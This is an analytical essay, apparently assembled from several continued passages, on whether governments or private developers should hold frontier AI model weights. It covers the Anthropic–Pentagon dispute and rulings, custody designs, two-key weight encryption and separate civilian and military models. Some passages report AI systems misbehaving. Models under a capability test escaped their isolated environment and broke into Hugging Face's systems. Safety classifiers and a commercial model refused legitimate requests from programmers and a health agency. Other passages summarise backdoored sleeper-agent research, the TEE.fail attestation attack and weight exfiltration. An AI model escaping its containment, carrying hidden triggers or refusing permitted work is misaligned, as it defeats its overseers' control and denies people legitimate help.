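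For now, a model's weights alone do not give their holder decisive force. An organisation would more plausibly have such force if it had the weights of a much stronger model, a very large supply of chips and the people to train a replacement. Only a few companies and governments are anywhere near that position, and their data centres are much harder to hide than a portable drive containing the weights.

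### Who holds a model during training

The premise that a company must hold the weights of any model it trains is stronger, because training consists of repeatedly running the model and adjusting its weights. The developer must therefore be able to run the model throughout training.

A developer also uses its model before releasing it. Staff test checkpoints to see whether training is going well. In later stages of training, they set the model tasks such as programming problems and reward the attempts that succeed. The developer also gives its own researchers access to new models, sometimes months before customers get them. Training a model requires running it, whereas a contractor at Pantex can assemble a warhead without setting it off.

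If the state took over a model on completion, as it accepts a finished fighter jet, the company would therefore still have a period of private use, with whatever dangers the model poses during that time. In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking a test of their ability to attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards reduced. They escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

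OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model, which no customer had received. Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. OpenAI was testing what the models could do, and any responsible holder, including a government, would have to run such tests.

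The incident also complicates Smith's picture of a company with an obedient superintelligence. OpenAI owned the models and kept them on its own systems, yet they acted against the purpose of the test and, for a time, outside the company's control. Holding the models let OpenAI run, change and stop them, but did not guarantee that they would do as it intended. Smith allows for this by assuming that the superintelligence does not become fully autonomous. If it did, neither a company nor a state that held the weights would control it.

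None of this requires a company to keep the weights on its own property. Developers already rent some of their data centres from cloud companies, so another firm may physically hold the machines they train on. A government could own the site instead, as the US government does at Pantex, and let the developer's staff work there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers confining a model's weights to a few data centres throughout training and use, perhaps the one that trained it and a small number of others, so that outsiders can monitor everything the model does.

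Researchers could then run and change a model without being able to leave with a copy, provided the security was good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop, and the site would also have to guard against its own staff. Whether technical locks could make this arrangement work is a separate engineering question, but if they did, developers could train a model without holding it independently. The premise is therefore true only if "hold" means being able to run the model, not having a copy that nobody else can take away.

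### Whether private decisive force is ever acceptable

American law already bars private parties from holding one kind of decisive force, nuclear weapons. Even the contractor at Pantex holds warheads only on the government's behalf. If an AI model ever gave its holder comparable power, it would be hard to justify exempting it from the same rule.

That rule allows private companies to do some of the work. Thompson's first option lets Anthropic keep training models as long as elected officials decide how the government uses them. Smith expects the state to take control "in some way" but does not say that it must shut the companies down or own them. The rule would make private training intolerable only if the company's own copy of a model were intolerable, and neither man clearly claims that about current models.

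Robert Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes a different objection. Predicting that a state will crush a rival does not justify its doing so, he argues, even though Thompson may well be right about how powerful governments behave (Wiblin, 2026). People can come to accept a harmful or unlawful act just because they expected it. Wiblin thinks Thompson moves from describing what states do to telling Anthropic, and everyone else, what they ought to put up with.

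This is a good objection to the part of Thompson's case that depends on power alone. It has less effect on his point that voters chose the president and not Amodei, or on Smith's argument that laws mean little if someone else can overpower the government, because those are reasons for thinking the state should have the monopoly. Smith blurs the difference himself by writing that the matter is not a question of law or norms, although his description of what a state is for relies on both.

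Wiblin also doubts that fear of private superweapons explains what the administration did. He argues that a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry instead of one company in a contract dispute. It would have made rules against careless development and leaks to China, asked Congress for new powers and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. This argument is about motive, so it doesn't refute the general case for state control. Wiblin says he more or less agrees that AI's power could justify government intervention, but he objects to treating all such intervention alike. He says a person can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief demands bribes to reopen them.

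It also matters which part of the state would be in charge. Gruber read Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, while Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, called it "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber noticed that Congress was missing from the affair. Congress wrote the law on custody of nuclear weapons in 1946, and a civilian agency held the bombs at first. A demand that "the state" hold AI could mean anything from custody by an agency under a similar law to one official giving orders to a company.

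Others reject the comparison with weapons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. They expect its effects to spread over decades as organisations change how they work. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse than restrict AI to a few approved holders, partly because restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those few.

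A model needs many other things before it can fight a war, which supports their distinction between capability and power. Their expectation of slow change is less reassuring about attacks on computers, because a model can do harm through connections that already exist, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A technology with many peaceful uses can also include something that no private party should have, as nuclear technology does.

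Smith raises the best-known comparison with general-purpose goods as an objection to his own argument. He writes in Noahpinion that a driver can kill many people with a car, but the public may own cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. Keeping AI agents from ordinary people would likewise deprive society of the productivity he expects from them. But he suspects that governments leave agents alone mainly because nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. He later added a reader's example of hobbyists' model aircraft, which developed into aircraft now used to destroy oil refineries.

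If AI models were regulated like cars, private owners could keep them but would face licensing, inspections and liability for harm. That is reasonable for a model whose worst likely misuse would do about as much harm as misuse of a car, but not for one that could kill millions of people, because punishment after the event would be useless. The rule against private decisive force is sound for models that dangerous. A government that applied it to much weaker models, however, would give up many of their benefits for little gain in safety.

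Someone would have to decide when a model had become a weapon. The law can define a warhead physically, but a model may gain a dangerous ability partway through training, and its developer may discover this only by testing it. By then the company already has the weights and any recent checkpoints. A state that wanted to stop private companies from ever holding such a model on their own would have to decide before training began where the weights could be kept, without knowing whether the model would turn out to be a weapon.

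## Government copies of Claude and other models, and what the developer still controls

The Pentagon runs private companies' AI models on networks the companies cannot access. Anthropic, which supplied some of the first of these models, sued the Pentagon in 2026 in a dispute partly about how much control a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it.

### How a model reaches a classified network

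A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so a developer cannot provide a model to it from its ordinary data centres, and someone has to bring the weights inside. Cloud companies often provide the computers. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, run separate data centres with security-cleared staff for secret government work.

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe how a model reaches military users. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model's security and compare its responses on realistic prompts with those from earlier models and people. Anthropic neither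 runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. Once the model passes, military staff use it through software from Anthropic's partners.

Anthropic cannot see what government users type into Claude. A monitoring program inside the government's network gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the program cannot block an answer. The commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can intervene while a customer is using it.

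An ordinary software company can send out a small correction, but Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the new model goes through the same tests. In sworn statements, the company said it could install an update only with the approval of both the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic also cannot shut the model down, but whoever runs the computers can, so the Pentagon can stop using Claude by telling its host to switch it off.

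The cloud company, rather than the government, may hold the weights of the government's copy. In Amazon's commercial service, Amazon keeps a developer's model in accounts that the developer cannot enter, and customers send requests to the model without receiving the weights. If the classified service works the same way, the cloud company holds the weights for the Pentagon somewhat as a contractor holds warheads at Pantex, except that the government doesn't own the data center.

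### OpenAI at the Pentagon and Los Alamos

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes. The contract refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. A few days later, the parties added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

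OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, and not install them on devices such as drones. It would keep running its own safety programs, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Dario Amodei called these measures "safety theater". But if OpenAI's description is accurate, it accepted weaker contractual limits than Anthropic wanted while keeping more technical control than Anthropic had.

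The arrangement at Los Alamos is closer to the way the government holds warheads. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network later that year. The copy of the weights is therefore on a government machine at a government site, and the model is run by staff of Triad, the contractor that operates Los Alamos. OpenAI has no ordinary connection to monitor or stop it. OpenAI still has its own copy of the weights, and there is no sign that it gave up ownership of the model.

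| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | OpenAI's model at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Classified systems, through cloud companies and contractors | Classified cloud | A government supercomputer |
| Developer's part after delivery | Answers feedback and trains replacements | Runs safety programs and provides cleared staff | Cleared researchers advise on safety and help to review uses |
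| Limits on use | Two contractual bans, which the Pentagon rejected | Lawful uses, with terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Review of proposed uses |

The two OpenAI columns are based on the company's own announcements, while the facts about Claude Gov were presented in a lawsuit in which the government had strong reason to challenge them.

### The two limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. The Pentagon terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

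In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

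In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why a promise to obey the law was not enough for him. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove vital to defence.

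Two episodes made the Pentagon doubt Anthropic as a supplier. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed at a meeting on 4 December that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. The contractor was Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and nobody has produced evidence that the company tried to stop it.

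Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

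Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

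His formal orders of 3 March were narrower, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. NNSA, which oversees the warhead laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. But on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei revised contract wording and told him "we are very close here".

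Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, in different courts because the two statutes have different rules for review. An ordinary federal court can review a designation under section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, and Anthropic sued in one in California. Only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit can hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic filed the second case there.

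### Evidence about an off-switch

The Pentagon's stated reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements that its staff could not log in to the Pentagon's systems or alter or shut down a model there. The weights do not change by themselves after delivery. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company made the same case to the Washington court, where it denied having any kind of "kill switch".

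The government did not rebut this and eventually dropped its claim. Rita Lin, the judge in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to a deployed model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. This is stronger evidence than the public has about remote interference with the F-35, because the party that alleged interference had access to the systems and dropped the allegation.

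A developer could plant hidden behaviour in a model to sabotage a customer before delivery, and the customer's tests might miss it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and then to behave badly. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has sabotaged a customer this way, and the same suspicion would apply to every developer's models.

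### The California ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), she described the underlying question as whether the military or a private company decides what an AI tool can safely do. The government appealed a week later, according to Anthropic's brief in the Washington case (2026). Lin gave her full judgment on 27 August.

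Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared attacks through a global computer industry. Lin decided that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary in this sense. She also found that Hegseth could not use the statute to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon had no record of considering milder measures.

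She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for treating it as a threat, and Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" in his announcement. The Pentagon's behaviour also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Michael kept negotiating after he signed the memo. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

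Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. Her objection was to penalties that went far beyond choosing another one.

### The Washington ruling

The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war, with Iran, had begun within days of the break with Anthropic.

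On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The 2018 Act, which does not mention an adversary, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The effect must be to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how the product works.

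Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that training shapes the model's design, and that a refusal denies the user something the model could otherwise do. The majority considered this manipulation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that Katsas called it a "certainty" and not just a risk. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the blog Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion.

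The lack of an off-switch did not change the outcome for Anthropic either. The majority said that the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude, since it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic would shape each new version through training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, says the court treated that training, together with the theoretical possibility of updates, as enough. The majority therefore did not require evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in place.

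According to the same analysis, the majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In the best-known case, in 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov has different safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence of how the military's model would behave.

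Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon could have taken a milder step, such as ending its contract. The majority allowed Hegseth a "clean break" without a slow study of every contractor's uses of Claude. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later put its case to the Pentagon and lost. It also found that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term, not from its public campaign for AI regulation.

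Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress did not mean the word to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

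The consequences could extend well beyond AI. A lawyers' summary in the National Law Review points out that a company selling online software can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and so could "deny" the government a function. On the majority's reading, this ordinary power might make the company a supply-chain risk.

Katsas and Rao were right that training gives a developer lasting influence over a copy it can no longer access. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Tests cover only a tiny share of the requests staff might make, and an unexpected refusal during a battle could get people killed. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI said it would not give the Pentagon a model without safety training. If that training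 is enough to make a supplier a risk, the government can designate any of these developers it chooses, which is the danger Henderson described.

The reasoning also doesn't fit the dispute well. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about two contract clauses, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon could have tested whether Claude Gov itself refused any lawful military task, but the majority let Hegseth act without doing so.

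The different statutes explain why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why Lin found retaliation for speech and the Washington judges found none. The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. On retaliation, it reasonably said that the refusal came first and would have ended the contract whatever Anthropic had said in public. The refusal is a weaker explanation for Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

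On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation stands, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

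### Who has which power

Anthropic and the Pentagon each have a copy of the model, so the five powers have to be assessed separately for each copy. The table shows who held them under the Claude Gov arrangement before the break.

| Power | The Pentagon's copy | Anthropic's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Anthropic, which licenses the model | Anthropic |
| Possession | The Pentagon, or a company hosting the model for it | Anthropic, partly on rented computers |
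| Custody | The Pentagon, through its host | Anthropic |
| Technical control | The Pentagon and its host can run or stop it; Anthropic has shaped how it behaves | Anthropic |
| Use authority | The Pentagon, within the contract's limits | Anthropic |

Anthropic could not shut off the Pentagon's copy of Claude the way SpaceX can cut off a Starlink customer, because Anthropic doesn't run the service. If the Pentagon broke the contract, Anthropic might not find out. If Anthropic did find out, it could sue or refuse to renew, but the model would keep working in the meantime.

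The Pentagon could fine-tune its own copy of a model to remove refusals it disliked, if its contract and the copy's host allowed it. Fine-tuning might also damage the model's other abilities, and Pentagon staff would have to test it again.

Anthropic's main leverage over the Pentagon is its control over access to its future models. A government copy doesn't improve after delivery, while developers release better models every few weeks. Lockheed Martin has similar leverage through F-35 upgrades and repairs, but a fighter that misses an upgrade is still useful for years. The talks about Mythos show how quickly the government can return to a supplier it has just expelled when that supplier has a new model.

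The Pentagon had no comparable control over Anthropic's own copy. Removing Claude from military systems did not take the weights away from the company or stop it selling Claude to others. The Washington court noted reports that Anthropic's value had risen above $900 billion since the ban. Ben Thompson worries that a private company might come to rival the state in power, but ending its military contract does almost nothing to prevent that. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, might have forced Anthropic to supply the government, but the company would still have kept its copy.

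### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made the best-known argument on democratic grounds against Anthropic's position. During the dispute he asked on X whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argued that even under a ban on targeting innocent civilians, someone has to decide who counts as a civilian, who is innocent and what counts as targeting. If a missile company could interpret those words and cut off supplies when it disagreed with the government, it would be making policy that voters could not change. Luckey has a commercial interest because he sells weapons to the Pentagon, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

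Former heads of the armed services, former senior national security officials and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The former service heads, writing with retired senior officers, argued that Hegseth was misusing his powers to punish a company that had displeased him, and that this would weaken the military.

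Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits themselves reasonable and said that no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. He was not hostile to military AI. He had led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone footage with AI, and was on the Pentagon's side of the dispute when Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested.

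Luckey's objection applies most strongly to the telephone call that Michael described, because a commander who needed a company's permission during an attack would lose part of the authority to decide how to fight. A limit agreed in advance is different, because officials can read it, refuse it and buy from someone else. The Pentagon had used Claude under both limits for about a year before it demanded their removal. The Pentagon's freedom to refuse would matter less if only one company had a model good enough for the job.

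The two limits also raise different kinds of questions. Banning the use of a model in autonomous weapons because it is unreliable resembles an aircraft maker's warning not to fly above a certain speed. The maker knows the product's faults, and the military loses little by listening, although it may still decide that a war justifies the risk. Mass surveillance is more of a political question, and Amodei complained that the law allowed too much of it. An elected legislature has a better claim to settle that than a company does. But Anthropic's competitors were not elected either, and a company that declines to help with something lawful does not prevent the government from doing it by other means.

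Congress could answer most of Luckey's objection by writing limits like these into law. The limits would then apply to every supplier's model and to any model the Pentagon trained itself, and voters could change them.

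## Ways to divide an AI model between a private developer and the state

Laws that limit what officials do with the Pentagon's copy of a model would leave the developer with its own copy. A state that wanted power over that copy too could own the laboratory that trains the model, or lock the weights so that neither the state nor the developer can run them alone. It could also commission a different model from the one the public uses, or leave the weights with the company and regulate what the company does with them. The United States has tried parts of the last option, while the others are mostly proposals.

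### A government-owned laboratory run by a contractor

If the government applied its Los Alamos arrangement to AI, it would own the data centre and the weights and pay a developer to train models there. Federal officials would decide when a training run began and who could use the resulting model. The developer's employees would keep the model running at the site, and government staff would send it requests. If the developer lost the contract, the government would keep the weights.

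*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the government might supervise such a project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs, and technical staff could stop work in an emergency. Staff would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For urgent warnings, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

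The paper also considers how the government could make companies take part. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce goods and services and compel firms to accept defence contracts. The government might use the Act to claim most of the leading chips for its own project, which could prevent large private training runs without nationalising any company. The paper concedes that this reading of the Act is contested, especially if Congress and the courts have not approved it.

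Under state custody, an AI laboratory would be harder to fund than a weapons laboratory. A warhead contractor can rely on a government fee because nobody else may buy its product, whereas AI developers pay for training with investors' money and customers' subscriptions. If the state owned the weights and kept them on its site, the developer would have nothing to sell, and Congress would have to replace the lost income every year. NNSA spends a little over $20 billion a year on all its operating contracts, while Anthropic alone was reportedly valued at more than $900 billion in 2026. If the government took over models that a company had already trained, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation.

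The government could recover some of the money by charging the public to use the model while it runs at the federal site. Officials would then be responsible for a service with hundreds of millions of users, many of them abroad, and people might not want to enter private or business information into a government computer. Alternatively, the state could license copies back to the developer for commercial use, which would restore the revenue but put the weights back on the developer's premises.

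Bruce Schneier, a computer security researcher, has argued since 2023 for public AI models that universities, non-profit groups or governments would build as an alternative to corporate ones. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released a similar model, Apertus, in September 2025. A public model leaves private companies to carry on as before, which avoids the problem of lost revenue but gives the state no custody of their models. The Swiss institutions also published the weights of their own model for anyone to copy.

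The state would have to end private training of the most capable models to gain something like its monopoly over warheads. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the Oxford research organisation Forethought tentatively opposed merging the leading companies' work. A merger would stop American companies racing one another, though it might make China race harder. A single site might be easier to defend, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. Forethought's main worry was concentration of power, since the leaders of the only project would face no rival with comparable AI. This is a strong objection to full state custody, which would require removing such rivals.

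The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission provides some of what a government AI laboratory would need. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, telling the department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools into one research platform. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scientists get computing power, decades of federal research data and access to the companies' models, and they can train specialised models. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is to have 100,000 NVIDIA chips.

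The mission does not give the government ownership of the companies' leading models or authority over how the companies train and release them. Trump's order required the department to set rules for who owns inventions made with its partners, which implies that private ownership will continue. The order provided no money, which has to come from Congress. With Genesis the government has secure sites, chips and expert users, but it would still need several hundred of the developers' researchers and a budget for training a leading model.

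### Forecasts of a government-led project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated how likely the United States is to lead such a project. They considered the first AI system to make leading researchers ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and designs, which the organisers called AIR-10. In principle, the speedup could be tested by having some research teams work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which was which.

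A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. The participants gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would be the first to build AIR-10, assuming it is first built in the United States and by 2035.

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
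|---|---|
| Government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Government hires a single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| Government nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
| Government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

The figure for a government laboratory is low because the participants thought officials would rather use private talent by less coercive means. An AI version of Los Alamos could count as either a contractor or a laboratory project, depending on who really led the work. If a government-led project succeeded, the participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

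Under the workshop's definition, the government could lead the project while a contractor kept its own copy of the finished model. The 34% is therefore not the probability that the state will have exclusive possession of AI, as it does of warheads.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The average 90% range ran from 11% to 61%, and the policy experts estimated 40% while the forecasters estimated 28%. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The organisers had shown participants 35 past American innovations, in which the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the advances in AI. A forecaster's answer therefore depends heavily on whether they think AIR-10 is more like a megaproject or a past advance in AI.

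### Weights that need two keys

A less drastic design would leave the developer as owner but encrypt the weights so that no one could run them without consent from both the developer and the state. It borrows from the coded locks on warheads in Europe and from the two keys on the old Thor missiles. One version would work like this:

1. The developer trains the model on protected computers, which encrypt the weights before saving them anywhere.
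2. The computers split the decryption key into two shares, one for the developer and one for the government.
3. Someone copies the encrypted file to approved machines, which may belong to either party or to a cloud company.
4. Before the model can run, each machine produces a signed report identifying its chips and software.
5. If both parties accept the report, each sends its share, encrypted so that only that machine can read it.
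6. The machine joins the shares and decrypts the weights inside protected memory. When the permission expires, it erases the key and the decrypted weights.

Splitting the key is the easy part. Suppose one digit of the key is 7. A computer picks a random digit for the developer, say 4, and gives the government 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. If the random digit were 9, the government would get 8, because 9 + 8 = 17 and the system keeps only the last digit. Either party's digit is compatible with every possible digit of the key, so neither learns anything about the key from its own share.

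The parties would also have to agree how long each permission lasts. If the developer had to renew its consent every day, it would have the kind of off-switch that the Pentagon wrongly suspected Anthropic of having. Permanent consent would let the Pentagon use its copy freely, so the lock would do little to protect the developer. The same choice would arise if the developer needed the government's share to run its own copies, because it could then serve customers only with official permission.

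Confidential computing, the technology that such a lock would need, already exists. It keeps data encrypted outside the processor and prevents the machine's operator from reading protected memory by ordinary means. NVIDIA has offered it for AI chips since its H100, and in one published benchmark it slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. In January 2026 the company said its new Vera Rubin system would protect a whole rack of 72 chips. Training is harder to protect, because it can involve tens of thousands of chips and because researchers constantly inspect and change what the model is doing.

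These protections are much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys that Intel's system uses to sign its reports. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine, including one with NVIDIA chips, look like an approved one. Intel and AMD don't consider physical attacks of this kind to be within the scope of what their products protect against. This is a serious gap in the design, because the lock is supposed to restrain both parties and one of them possesses the machines.

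Engineers could put the chips in a sealed case that erases its keys if anyone opens it, and both parties could post guards and inspectors around the building. Those measures would help, but the lock would then depend again on ordinary physical custody, with both parties guarding the same room.

Even perfect hardware would not help once someone had an unencrypted copy, because the weights would run on any suitable chips without a key. Unlike a warhead's built-in lock, encryption is separate from the thing it protects. An engineer who copied a checkpoint during training could bypass every lock added later, and the developer might never find out. The developer has to protect the model from the start of training, because a single lapse is enough to defeat the scheme permanently.

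Developers' current security mostly aims to make that first copy harder to get. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorise access to its weights, much like the rule for nuclear weapons, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. A fast connection could copy Mistral Large 4 in 14 minutes, but at 10 megabits a second it would take almost ten days. Such limits give the company time to notice an ordinary thief. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that companies may be unable to stop determined governments without state help.

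A user can also copy some of a locked model's abilities without having the key. In distillation, the user sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The copy is usually less capable than the original.

### Separate civilian and state models

A developer might keep a civilian AI model and deliver a restricted one to the state, much as Boeing sold airliners to the public and bombers to the Air Force. Each party would possess and run its own model. The state would own the restricted weights if its contract gave it title, and the company could sell the civilian model without permission. This would work only if the civilian model lacked the restricted model's dangerous abilities.

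Anthropic's Fable and Mythos do not meet that condition, since they are one model with different safeguards. The safeguards also show how hard it is to separate the two kinds of use. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempts to attack computers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately made them block many requests that were probably harmless, because a looser setting would have let more harmful ones through. As a result, programmers who only wanted to repair their own software had requests refused.

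The developer could instead train one general model, then train a copy further for the state. The copy would differ meaningfully from the civilian model if the extra training used secret data that the company could not get elsewhere, such as recordings of foreign submarines. If the training used public data and known methods, the company could repeat it on the civilian model. The company's researchers would also have access to the restricted model during training unless the work took place on a government site.

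Training separate models from the start offers the best chance of a lasting difference between them, at least for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This hardly affected the models' unrelated abilities, and they stayed poor at the subject even after the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they had less than a hundredth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4.

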